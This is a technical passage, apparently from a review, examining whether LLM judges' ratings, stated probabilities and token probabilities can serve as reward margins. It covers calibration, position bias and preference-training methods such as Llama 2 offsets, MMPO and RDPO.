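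Bias toward particular digits also affects the probabilities. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that on a 0–4 scale, models with 3 and 7 billion parameters favored a 2, while larger models' ratings moved toward the scores people gave. If a judge always put 20% of its probability on the middle score, every gap between expected scores would shrink by a fifth, which a multiplier could undo. A bias that varied with the prompt would be harder to correct.

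Wang and colleagues came closest to testing whether the distance between ratings is meaningful when they compared predicted preferences with the share of human votes on MT-Bench. Using expected scores instead of GPT-4o's written ratings cut the average squared error from 0.145 to 0.097. But their formula divides the gap between the two expected scores by a measure of how large and uncertain the difference is. If the judge is certain of both ratings, a 9 against an 8 and a 9 against a 3 produce the same prediction. The result therefore supports using the judge's probabilities to predict which response will win, but it doesn't show whether a gap of 6 means more than a gap of 1.

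Many commercial models don't expose their probabilities, and activations are available only to people who can run the model themselves. Everyone else can approximate the expected score by sampling ratings repeatedly and averaging them. For the judge that gave answer A probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, single ratings have a standard deviation of 0.6, so an average of 20 will typically be off by about 0.13. Such averages would put answers at 7.8 and 8.2 in the right order nearly every time, but would put answers at 7.8 and 7.9 in the wrong order about 30% of the time.

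## Prompts that ask how much better one answer is

A developer can ask the judge directly how much better one answer is than another, instead of subtracting one rating from the other. Both answers are then in the same prompt, and the method works even with commercial models that don't provide token probabilities.

The margin a judge states might predict correctness, meaning that its verdicts are right more often when the margin is large. The stated margin might also rise with the reward margin, or even be proportional to it, so that doubling one doubles the other. It can predict correctness without tracking the reward margin. For example, a judge that can't reliably compare answers to a legal question might state a small margin even though one answer is far better, and that small margin would usefully warn the developer not to trust the verdict.

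### Ways to ask

The table paraphrases six kinds of prompt, using the two answers about why the sky is blue.

| Kind of prompt | Question | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Graded comparison | Is A slightly, clearly or far better than B? | Far better |
| Stated probability | What is the probability that A is better than B? | 0.97 |
| Confidence score | Which is better, and how sure are you from 0 to 100? | A, 95 |
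| Anchored scale | Score this answer from 0 (wrong explanation) to 5 (correct and complete). | 4 for A, 0 for B |
| Critique | What is missing from this answer? | A doesn't say why blue light scatters more. |
| Comparison of differences | Is A's lead over B larger than C's lead over D? | Yes |

A confidence score is nearly the same as a stated probability when the confidence has a clear meaning. The prompt in *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) tells the judge to explain its reasoning, choose an answer, and score from 0 to 100 how likely its choice is to be correct, so choosing A with a confidence of 95 amounts to a probability of 0.95 that A is correct. Landesberg also tried a confidence scale from 1 to 5, but a 4 on that scale doesn't correspond to any probability until someone checks how often the judge is right when it gives a 4. The paper recommends stated probabilities over this scale but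 doesn't report how well calibrated the scale was.

### From a probability to a margin

The Bradley–Terry model turns a reward margin into a probability, so running it backwards turns a probability p into a margin:

margin = log(p / (1 − p))

With the natural logarithm, probabilities of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.99 give margins of about 1.4, 2.2 and 4.6. The step from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the odds from 9:1 to 99:1, so it adds about three times as much to the margin as the step from 0.80 to 0.90, even though the probability rises by slightly less.

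Overconfidence therefore does the most damage near 1. The table shows what happens when a judge overstates the probability by five percentage points.

| Stated probability | Implied margin | Correct margin | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.80 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.90 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

A stated probability of 1 gives an infinite margin, so a developer has to set a cap. A judge that rounds probabilities to two decimal places also can't express any margin between 3.9 and 4.6, the margins for probabilities of 0.98 and 0.99.

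Stated probabilities are often too high. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes research in which models listed several candidate answers with a confidence for each, and the confidences often added up to more than 1. A judge of two answers could make the same mistake. If it gives A a 0.8 chance of being better in one session and B a 0.6 chance in another, A's margin in log-odds is 1.4 from the first reply and −0.4 from the second. Asking for all the probabilities together, and telling the model they must add up to 1, improved calibration on several datasets but made it worse for the small model Qwen3 4B on a set of olympiad problems.

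The conversion also assumes that p is the share of people who would prefer A. A judge asked for "the probability that A is better" could reasonably report its own certainty instead, which might be 99% even if only 75 out of 100 readers would choose A. Asking how many out of 100 readers would choose A would fit the Bradley–Terry model better. Even a perfect answer would not measure how much the difference matters, which was Whitfill and Slocum's objection to relying on vote shares.

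### Stated probabilities against token probabilities

On 490 pairs, Landesberg found an average calibration error of 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. The difference looks much larger when the results are converted into margins. In the table, the "actual" margin is the one that matches how often answer A had the better reference label.

| Probability given to A | Stated: implied margin | Stated: actual margin | Token: implied margin | Token: actual margin |
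|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | −1.6 | −2.0 | −3.5 | −0.8 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | −0.9 | −0.4 | −0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 0.4 |

In the top range, the token probability for A averaged 0.98, but A was better only 61% of the time, so the implied margin was almost nine times the actual one. Stated probabilities in the same range averaged 0.88, and A was better 76% of the time, so the implied margin was 1.7 times the actual one.

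The advantage of stated probabilities doesn't depend on how Landesberg averaged the errors. The paper weights every range equally, regardless of how many pairs fall in it. But most of the token probabilities were below 0.2 or above 0.8, where their error was 0.29 or 0.37. The error of the stated probabilities was at most 0.23 in any range.

Only stated probabilities below 0.2 or above 0.8 predicted which answer had the better label. As the stated probability rose from about 0.3 to 0.7, A was better in 41%, 53% and 46% of pairs. Even if the pairs were spread evenly, each range would contain only about a hundred, so chance could explain the drop from 53% to 46%. Still, the data give no evidence that A is more likely to be better at a margin of 0.8 than at a margin of −0.3. The labels also probably came from GPT-5's own ratings, so the experiment shows at best that extreme stated margins predict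 correctness.

Landesberg suggests that token probabilities are overconfident because they reflect a choice the model has already made, while asking the model for a probability forces it to consider its uncertainty. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

In another experiment, the judge had to give a 95% interval around each rating. Only 74% of the intervals contained the reference label, so they were too narrow. Their width still correlated (0.26) with how much a system would gain by looking up the reference labels instead of trusting the judge, while the gap between the top two ratings had almost no correlation with that gain. The width was only weakly related to whether the judge chose wrongly (0.08), but more strongly related to how much worse a wrong choice was than the best answer (0.34).

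### Does the number follow people's preferences?

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) comes closest to comparing a judge's confidence with the strength of human preferences. Two of the paper's authors used descriptions of different kinds of students to choose between pairs of answers on the students' behalf, without seeing the judge's output or each other's choices. They agreed on 55% of the comparisons where the judge's confidence was lowest and 82% of those where it was highest.

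The paper compares these rates with what the judge's probabilities predict. If each person independently chooses the judge's favorite with probability p, they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

The predicted rates of 52% and 82% correspond to p of about 0.6 and 0.9, or margins of 0.4 and 2.2. So the judge's confidence rose with the strength of the preference and was roughly the right size at both ends.

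This is encouraging, but two people are a very small panel, and they were guessing what students would want. The judge chose their answer in 119 of the 142 comparisons where they agreed. In the other 23, a margin based on the judge's probability would have had the wrong sign, however well calibrated the judge was on average.

A judge's verdicts can also indicate margins even if the judge never states a number. In Landesberg's test on 7,000 pairs, the share of correct verdicts rose from 66.3% on pairs with small gaps between their reference labels to 94.1% on pairs with large ones. Larger differences are easier to detect, so a developer could estimate a margin by counting how often an answer wins. Asking one judge the same question repeatedly wouldn't work well, because the win rate would mostly reproduce the judge's overconfident token probabilities.

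*From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a system that instead compares each option with many others, making about 30 pairwise judgments per option on each quality of interest. The judge may reply that the difference is negligible. The system fits a Bradley–Terry model to the wins and losses, and the resulting scores give a margin for every pair, including pairs the judge never compared.

### Correcting for order

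Position bias affects any margin that comes from a comparison. Qian and colleagues warn that this makes it risky to fit a Bradley–Terry model to a judge's raw probabilities. Developers usually correct for the bias by presenting the two answers in both orders, but how they combine the two replies can change the margin by a factor of ten.

Suppose A's true margin over B is 1, and the judge adds 3 to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first. It then gives A a probability of 0.98 when A comes first and 0.12 when A comes second.

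| Method | Resulting margin |
|---|---|
| Average the two probabilities, then convert | 0.2 |
| Convert each probability, then average | 1 |
| Count only verdicts that are the same in both orders | 2 |

Averaging the probabilities gives 0.55, which makes the answers look almost equal. Converting them to log-odds first gives 4 and −2, which average to 1, and the bias cancels. The last method, which *From Weights to Words* uses, also removes the bias, but it doubles the margin. A wins in both orders 11.7% of the time and B wins in both 1.6% of the time, so the odds are 7.4 to 1 instead of 2.7 to 1. The margins double for every pair, and so stay proportional, if the bias always adds the same amount and the two verdicts are independent, but real judges may not meet these conditions.

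Averaging the probabilities is nonetheless a good way to decide which verdicts to trust. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) used the average as a measure of confidence and found it better calibrated than standard measures and better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. Their system withholds a verdict when confidence is below a threshold, which they set to keep the error rate within a chosen limit. With a limit of 10%, between 9.7% and 9.9% of the verdicts it gave were wrong. Averaging pulls verdicts that depend on order toward 50%, which is useful here because they deserve little trust. But it can also make a large reward margin look small, so the result is evidence about whether a verdict is correct, not about how much better one answer is.

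### What "slightly better" is worth

Graded comparisons avoid false precision, but someone still has to turn their verbal labels into numbers. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes several conventions for doing this with human labels. The developers of Llama 2 tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Another approach assigns each label a probability.

| Label | Margin set by hand | Probability set by hand | Margin implied by that probability |
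|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 0.95 | 2.9 |
| Better | 2 | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| Negligibly better | 0 | 0.65 | 0.6 |

The two conventions space the labels differently. The first uses equal steps, and *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does too by default. In the second, the step from "better" to "significantly better" is about twice as large as the others. None of these numbers comes from measuring what annotators meant.

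Afsharrad and colleagues learn the spacing from data with an ordinal model. It treats each label as covering a range of margins, with *cut-points* marking where one label ends and the next begins. If m is A's margin over B and c is the cut-point at the top of a label's range, then

P(annotator chooses this label or a lower one) = σ(c − m)

Suppose the cut-points are 0.3, 1.2 and 2.5, with matching negative values for pairs where B is better. For a pair with a margin of 1, the model predicts that 18% of annotators will call A significantly better, 27% better and 22% slightly better. Another 12% will call the answers about equal, and 21% will prefer B. Training adjusts the reward model and the cut-points together to make the labels annotators gave as likely as possible. If annotators use "slightly better" for a wide range of differences, training can move the cut-points on either side of that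 label further apart.

The unit is less well determined than the order of the cut-points. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that once a model places every training label in the right range, multiplying all its rewards and cut-points by the same number above 1 always improves its training score. In their experiments, the rewards and cut-points kept growing unless the researchers penalized large cut-points, so the strength of that penalty helps determine the size of the margins.

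The researchers tested the model on 448 new pairs from HelpSteer2, which people had rated on a seven-level scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". It predicted the exact level for 29.7% of pairs and came within one level for 72.5%. Random guessing would get the exact level 14% of the time. On HelpSteer3, a similar dataset, the figures were about 55% and 85%.

They also fitted cut-points to reward models that had already been trained with hand-set numbers. The resulting models predicted the exact label for only 11% to 16% of the new pairs, about as often as random choice. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn the cut-points and rewards together. But they fitted these cut-points on the same pairs they had used to train the reward models, and a model's margins are often larger on its training pairs than on new ones. Fitting the cut-points on pairs not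 used in training might have worked much better.

The model's RewardBench score provides almost no evidence about whether its margins are right. When the researchers randomly moved every training label one level up or down, the average score was 0.846, compared with 0.843 for the original labels. Careless strength labels therefore didn't lower the score, and RewardBench can't be used to find errors in strength because it only tests whether answers are ordered correctly.

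When the ordinal model ranked a pair wrongly, it scored the worse answer higher by 0.5 on average, compared with 3.8 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. Some of this improvement may reflect a smaller reward scale, since the penalty on cut-points keeps all the rewards small, including those for pairs the model ranks correctly.

The held-out predictions show that the learned margins rise with the strength of human preferences. They can't show that the margins are proportional to it, because the human labels give only an order. They also concern how people, rather than language models, use labels such as "slightly better". A developer could fit cut-points to a language model's grades in the same way, using pairs with known vote shares, but the cut-points would hold across prompts only if the model used "slightly better" for the same size of difference each time.

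### Anchors and missing content

An anchored scale describes what particular scores mean or gives an example of each. *From Weights to Words* includes a version with whole-number scores from 0 to 5, but uses it only for quick checks during development. This version needs one call per option instead of about 30, but according to the paper it is more likely to drift, so that the same score means different things for different options. In some of the experiments on odd scales, describing the ends of the scale made scores more consistent but didn't make the steps between scores equal. Example answers could help with the unequal steps if someone had already measured the margins between those answers from people's votes. A judge would then only have to decide which examples a new answer falls between.

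In Stranges and Yang's method, What Is Missing, the judge writes down what an answer lacks instead of giving a number. A separate model then converts the answer and the critique into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meanings. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The idea is that if a critique lists a lot of missing material, its embedding will point away from the answer's. If the judge finds nothing missing, the score is automatically 1.

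The critique lets a person see why an answer scored badly. The scores are also finer-grained than ordinary ratings by the same judge. Only 2% of pairs tied, compared with 43%, and the average gap rose from 0.93 to 1.40 points on a ten-point scale.

Neither figure shows that the gaps measure quality, since random numbers between 1 and 10 would almost never tie and would differ by 3 on average. Similarity of meaning also doesn't measure how serious an omission is. A critique that repeats most of an answer about a drug, then adds that the answer leaves out the lethal dose, could be very similar to the answer and so give it a high score.

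Stranges and Yang tested the scores by training a model on the resulting preferences. The trained model beat the starting model on 52.0% of 1,000 prompts, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on ordinary ratings and 49.9% for one trained on random choices. The differences were not statistically significant. The study shows only that there are fewer ties. It supports none of the three claims about margins, because Stranges and Yang did not compare the score gaps with human preferences.

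### Asking which difference is larger

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose replacing the number with another comparison. An annotator sees two pairs of answers, with the better answer in each already known, and says which pair has the larger difference. If A's lead over B is larger than C's lead over D, then

r*(A) − r*(B) > r*(C) − r*(D)

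Stevens required an interval scale to have a procedure for comparing differences, and this question comes close to one. Enough consistent answers over a wide enough range of differences would determine the margins up to a common unit. The pairs can also come from different prompts, so the question can put a poem and a tax answer on one scale. The question also works for Whitfill and Slocum's example of the spelling mistake and the dangerous medical advice, because an annotator can say that correcting the medical advice is the larger improvement. Their labelers made a similar trade-off when they stated payments out of a fixed budget for all the prompts.

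In their main experiments, Chittepu and colleagues generated the replies from the gaps between scores that language models had given in UltraFeedback, instead of asking anyone how much better one answer was. They trained models on the replies without the scores, then compared the margins the models learned with the original gaps. They used both rank correlation, which depends only on the order, and linear correlation, which also depends on the spacing.

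They built the training data in two ways. In one version, every pair of answers appeared equally often as the stronger pair. In the other, they drew pairs at random, so pairs with strong preferences appeared more often as the stronger pair. Both versions ordered the margins about equally well, but the version with equal appearances had a much lower linear correlation. Its margins rose with the reference gaps, but not in proportion to them. For example, if gaps of 1, 2 and 3 produced margins of 1, 2 and 9, the order would be perfect but the last margin would be three times too large.

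Even a perfect linear correlation would not prove that margins are proportional. If every margin were 2 points above the reference gap, the correlation would be perfect, but gaps of 1 and 2 would become 3 and 4, and the second would no longer be twice the first. The reference gaps also came from models' ratings, so a perfect match would reproduce any errors in those ratings.

### Confidence as a weight on training pairs

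Some uses don't require a margin in the reward's own unit. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, used a judge's confidence to decide how much each training pair should count. Their judges were tiny models with 125 million or 500 million parameters. The researchers added a layer that outputs a score, trained each judge on a fraction of the human preferences, usually 30%, and had it label the remaining pairs. The confidence thus came from the difference between two learned scores and not from a prompt, but the same formula would work with a stated probability:

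weight = 2p − 1

Here p is the probability that the judge's preferred answer is better. The weight rises from 0 at p = 0.5, where neither answer is favored, to 1 at p = 1. Unlike the log-odds, it is not very sensitive to overconfidence when p is near 1. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 more than doubles the log-odds but increases the weight only from 0.80 to 0.98.

Afzali and colleagues measured success by how often a separate reward model scored the trained model's answer above the starting model's. Training Qwen2.5 7B on the weighted labels gave an average of 70.6% across four datasets, compared with 65.1% for training on all the human labels. Two of those datasets were subsets of a third. An older method that used a small model's labels without weights also did worse in most tests, but its labels agreed with people only 55% of the time on average, compared with 65% for the new judges, so that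 comparison can't isolate the effect of the weights.

A comparison of four weighting formulas is more informative, because the judge was the same for all four. The table gives the average success rate over three sets of preferences.

| Weight on each pair | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 2p − 1 | 72.7% |
| p | 69.4% |
| One-fifth of the margin, up to a maximum weight of 1 | 70.1% |
| The margin, up to a maximum weight of 1 | 68.4% |

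Using p alone as the weight gives a pair half the maximum weight even when p is 0.5, so the first result suggests that heavily discounting uncertain pairs helps. Discarding them worked less well. Across two model families, keeping only the most confident 30% of pairs averaged 68.5%, compared with 72.3% for weighting all the pairs.

These results fit the view that confident labels are right more often, although confident pairs might also be more useful for training for another reason, such as a larger difference between the answers. The results don't show that the judge's margin is proportional to the reward margin. The weight that was proportional to the judge's margin over the widest range did worse than 2p − 1, which levels off as the margin grows. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the ranking of the formulas could change. In this experiment, the judge's numbers didn't have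 to measure how much better the chosen answers were to be a useful guide to which labels to trust.

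## Training trials that use rating gaps

Developers who believe that a rating gap measures how much better one answer is than another can build it into the training loss. Standard Bradley–Terry training minimizes −log σ(d) for each pair, where d is the margin that the model in training gives the preferred answer. A reward model computes d as the difference between its scores for the two answers, while DPO derives it from the answers' probabilities. The table shows four ways to add a rating gap g to this loss.

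| Use of the gap | Loss for one pair | Effect when g = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | −g log σ(d) | The pair counts twice as much as a pair with a gap of 1 |
| Offset | −log σ(d − g) | Training pushes d past 2, with no upper limit |
| Soft label | Cross-entropy with a target of σ(γg) | Training pulls d toward 2γ |
| Squared error | (d − g)² | Training pulls d toward 2 |

Confidence weights and the weights in Direct Advantage Regression, both described above, are versions of the first method. Soft labels and squared errors depend more on the spacing of the ratings, because they set a target for d.

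### Strength labels from people

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early family of open chat models, used an offset based on human labels. Annotators marked the better answer as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better". Meta trained one version of its helpfulness reward model without an offset and two with offsets, which were three times as large in one version as in the other. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each version ordered correctly.

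| Offsets, from strongest to weakest label | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The offsets helped a little, mostly on pairs with a clear winner. Tripling them changed average accuracy by only 0.1 points, so accuracy is almost no help in choosing their size. But the offsets also pushed the reward scores toward two extremes, and larger offsets did this more strongly. Meta's researchers warned that PPO can be sensitive to such shifts.

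Meta later dropped the offset. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its benefits diminished as the amount of data grew. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that most developers still keep only a record of which answer won, and that there is no standard way to use the strength of a preference.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) compared the losses on the same data. Annotators saw two answers, rated each on a five-point scale, and then marked one as slightly better, better or much better. The strength of the preference correlated at 0.90 with the gap between the helpfulness ratings, so rating gaps and directly stated margins largely agree when people see both answers. Part of this agreement came from averaging the three most similar labels for each pair and dropping pairs with widely scattered labels. Ratings also missed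 some differences, since 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings still had a consistent winner.

They then trained reward models based on Llama 3.1 70B with three losses: one without strength information, one with strengths of 1, 2 and 3 as offsets, and one with the same numbers as weights. They also used the three losses in DPO.

| Loss | Reward model, RewardBench | Reward model first trained on ratings, RewardBench | DPO model, AlpacaEval | DPO model, Arena-Hard |
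|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| Offset | 91.5 | 93.0 | 41.1 | 52.6 |
| Weight | 92.7 | 93.7 | 41.0 | 52.9 |

AlpacaEval uses a judge to compare a model's answers to chat instructions with a fixed reference model's answers. Weights improved the reward models by about a point, and offsets helped little or not at all. In the DPO models, the differences were well within the margin of error. A model trained only to predict the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, about as well as the best model trained only on preferences. Careful human ratings are therefore useful training data, but knowing how strongly an answer was preferred added little to knowing which answer was preferred.

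### Ratings from GPT-4

Human strength labels are expensive, so researchers looked for other sources of margins. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) took them from a reward model's confidence. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes INF-ORM, a system that had GPT-4o label answers as slightly better, better or much better, and gave these labels values of 1, 3 and 10. A "much better" pair counted ten times as much as a "slightly better" one in INF-ORM, but only three times as much in the work by Wang and colleagues.

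*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4's ratings on a scale of 1 to 10 as soft labels. Its method, MMPO, multiplies the rating gap by a number γ and treats the result as a reward margin. A gap of 2 gives a target probability of 73% when γ is 0.5 and 88% when γ is 1. The researchers chose γ by its accuracy on validation data, so they did not assume that a rating point equals a unit of reward, only that a point has the same value on every pair.

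MMPO scored higher than DPO on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10. Training on UltraFeedback gave gains of 0.13 points for Gemma 7B, 0.17 for Llama 3 8B and 0.01 for Gemma 2B. The two Gemma models gained more, 0.74 and 0.44 points, when the margins came from votes on Reddit posts. MMPO's predicted probabilities also matched human preferences better than DPO's did.

To test whether simpler changes would work as well, Kim and colleagues tried discarding pairs with small rating gaps and, separately, softening every label by the same amount.

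| Training of Gemma 7B on UltraFeedback | Share of pairs used | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| MMPO | 100% | 7.53 |
| DPO | 100% | 7.40 |
| DPO, gaps above 0 | 94% | 6.93 |
| DPO, gaps above 1 | 58% | 7.03 |
| DPO, gaps above 2 | 35% | 7.07 |
| DPO, every label softened by 0.1 | 100% | 7.12 |
| DPO, every label softened by 0.2 | 100% | 7.12 |

Neither alternative matched MMPO, but MMPO's own gain was only 0.13 and could be chance. Removing the 6% of pairs with tied ratings lowered the score by 0.47, more than three times that gain. Tied pairs probably aren't that valuable, so it is more likely that scores vary a lot from one training run to the next. Filtering sometimes helped with the noisier Reddit votes, so the value of discarding close pairs seems to depend on how often their labels are wrong.

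### How RDPO uses the gap

Viano and colleagues start from the RLHF objective and add the judge's rating r̂ to the reward r that the model would learn from preferences:

total reward = r + (β/β₁) × r̂

A smaller β₁ gives the ratings more influence. They then follow the same steps as DPO, which leads to a method called Rating DPO, or RDPO. Let Δ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer, minus the same amount for the rejected answer. For one pair,

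RDPO loss = −log σ(βΔ − (β/β₁) × g)

This is DPO with an offset equal to the rating gap times β/β₁. If the gap is 2 and β is 0.1, the offset is 2 when β₁ is 1/10 and 8 when β₁ is 1/40. The strength of the push in the table is the slope of the loss, which can't exceed 1.

| | Plain DPO | β₁ = 1/10 | β₁ = 1/40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset for a gap of 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Loss at the start of training | 0.69 | 2.13 | 8.00 |
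| Strength of the push at the start | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Strength of the push once βΔ reaches 2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Share of people who would prefer the answer if the offset were its reward margin | 50% | 88% | 99.97% |

For βΔ to reach 2, Δ must reach 20. Small changes per token can produce this, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For example, it is enough to make each of 100 tokens in the preferred answer 10% more likely and each of 100 tokens in the rejected answer 10% less likely. An offset of 8 requires a change in log-probability four times as large.

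The preferences can't show which offset is right. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the loss is lowest when

βΔ = reward margin + (β/β₁) × g

A model can satisfy this equation for any β₁, and the lowest possible loss is the same for every β₁. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* proves a related result for a model in which each prompt has its own noise level. Known margins can determine that noise level only if they are not differences between fixed per-answer scores. Rating gaps are always such differences, so they cannot determine it.

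The equation also shows that RDPO counts accurate ratings twice. If g equals the reward margin and β₁ equals β, the trained model's margin is double the true one, as if the developer had halved the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

The second method, ML-RDPO (ML for maximum likelihood), treats each gap as a noisy measurement of the reward margin. It assumes that the noise follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a variance of V. The loss adds a squared error to DPO:

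ML-RDPO loss = −log σ(βΔ) + (g − βΔ)² / (2V)

A small V means high trust in the ratings. Because the two terms are separate, ML-RDPO can use pairs that have a preference but no ratings.

### What the theorems promise

The theorems use the average squared error introduced earlier, taken over pairs of answers from the model that generated the data:

Err(r̂) = average of (reward margin − rating gap)²

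An earlier result limits how far a DPO-trained model can fall short of the best possible one, counting both reward and the penalty for drift. The limit is proportional to √(C × Err_DPO), where

Err_DPO = c × R² × e^(4R) × log(|Π|/δ) / N

Here N is the number of training pairs, R is the largest possible reward, |Π| is the number of models that training could produce, δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, and c is a constant that is large when the training data rarely contain the kinds of answers that the candidate models give.

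For RDPO, Viano and colleagues prove that the shortfall is at most proportional to

√(C × min{Err_DPO, Err(r̂)})

They call the first consequence *acceleration*. If Err_DPO is 1 and Err(r̂) is 0.04, the limit is one-fifth of DPO's. The second is *robustness*. If the ratings are poor, the minimum is Err_DPO, so the guarantee is no worse than DPO's.

Both consequences depend on setting β₁ to β × Err(r̂)/Err_DPO, which requires knowing the error of the ratings. More preferences reduce Err_DPO but leave Err(r̂) unchanged, so with enough data the ratings stop helping. The diminishing returns at Meta fit this pattern, though Meta used human labels in a reward model.

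The limit for ML-RDPO is proportional to

√(C × min{e^R × R², R² + V} × log(|Π|/δ) / N)

apart from logarithmic factors. If R is 5 and V is 1, the first expression in the braces is about 3,710 and the second is 26. The same guarantee then needs about 140 times fewer pairs. Viano and colleagues call this an exponential improvement, and the reason is intuitive. Margins of 5 and 6 correspond to win rates of 99.3% and 99.8%, so telling them apart from votes takes a great many votes, whereas an accurate rating gap reveals the difference at once.

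This second theorem makes stronger assumptions about the judge. Its limit keeps shrinking as N grows because the noise averages out, which happens only if the ratings have no systematic error. A judge that consistently overrates long answers violates that assumption. The theorem also assumes that the preference and the rating gap have independent errors. If the preferred answer is the one that GPT-4 rated higher, as in the usual preparation of UltraFeedback, a single rating error can affect both the preference and the gap.

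### Is the error small for GPT-4?

Viano and colleagues assume that Err(r̂) is small for UltraFeedback because they consider GPT-4 a "(rather) reliable evaluator", but a judge can reliably pick the better answer and still have a large Err(r̂). Suppose every rating gap is twice the reward margin. The judge orders every pair correctly, but each gap is off by the full size of the margin, so Err(r̂) is the same as for a judge that gives every answer the same score.

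The gaps in Kim and colleagues' data allow a rough check of whether one rating point equals one unit of reward. About 6% of pairs were tied, 36% had gaps above 0 and up to 1, 23% had gaps above 1 and up to 2, and 35% had larger ones. If the gaps are whole numbers and equal the reward margins, people should prefer GPT-4's choice at least 83% of the time, counting ties as half. In the study of Direct Advantage Regression, GPT-4's ratings agreed with people on 74% to 79% of pairs. That study used different prompts and answers, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that treating one point as one unit of reward overstates the margins a little and isn't far off on average.

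An average can hide large errors on individual pairs, however, and Err(r̂) squares those errors. Rounding ratings to whole numbers would alone add about 0.17 to Err(r̂), and a one-point error in a random direction on each rating would add another 2. Errors of that size are plausible, given how far judges' scores moved when experiments changed only the scale.

Wang and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment in which a small Llama 2 model trained on UltraFeedback scored below 55% on the hard chat pairs in RewardBench, where guessing gives 50%. The experimenters attributed the low score to noisy labels. The model's small size may also have lowered the score, but the result would be surprising if the ratings were very accurate.

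Viano and colleagues tuned β₁ instead of measuring the error. They trained Zephyr 7B with five values of β₁ and measured the win rate for each on AlpacaEval. The win rates have standard errors of 1.1 to 1.5 points.

| β₁ | Offset for a gap of 2 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 11.7% |
| 1/10 | 2 | 23.4% |
| 1/40 | 8 | 17.8% |
| 1/100 | 20 | 16.0% |
| 1/125 | 25 | 15.2% |
| Starting model, no training | – | 15.1% |

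The opponent was probably GPT-4, as in the main experiments. The paper names the starting model instead, but a model should win about half its comparisons with itself.

The best setting happens to make one rating point equal to one unit of reward, which would be encouraging if it held for other models. But for SmolLM2 1.7B, a much smaller model, the best β₁ was 0.005. If β was still 0.1, a rating gap of 2 became an offset of 40 instead of 2. The ratings were no more accurate for the small model, so the best β₁ can't be a measure of their quality. The theorem implies that a smaller model should, if anything, need the ratings less, because it has fewer possible versions. Viano and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain the difference.

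The tuned V is even harder to interpret as an error. The best value was 1/100, which would mean that GPT-4's gaps are typically within 0.1 points of the reward margin, but rounding to whole numbers alone produces a typical error of 0.4. With V at 1, a more believable value, the win rate was 2.4%, far below the untrained model's.

At V = 1/100 and a rating gap of 2, the squared-error term starts at 200 and the preference term at 0.69, so ML-RDPO learned almost entirely from the ratings. Distilled DPO, an earlier method with only the squared-error term, did worse in the main experiments. But Viano and colleagues trained it with a learning rate ten times lower, which might explain the difference.

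### Results on three models

The main experiments used versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B, all trained on UltraFeedback. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared their answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, giving six tests across the three models and two benchmarks. RDPO had the highest win rate in three tests and came second or third in the others. ML-RDPO won two, and RPO, an earlier method that also uses ratings, won one. Methods that used only preferences or only ratings won none.

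RDPO also did well when Viano and colleagues compared the trained models directly. In separate experiments on SmolLM2 models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, RDPO beat the starting model more than 90% of the time. When the researchers removed half the ratings from Mistral's training data, ML-RDPO still did better than DPO.

These results are good evidence that the methods work as training recipes, but weaker evidence that rating gaps measure reward margins, partly because the comparison with DPO was uneven. RDPO used the best of five values of β₁, while DPO's β stayed at 0.1. The tuning used AlpacaEval, one of the two test benchmarks. This overlap can't fully explain the results, because RDPO's three wins all came on Arena-Hard, the other benchmark.

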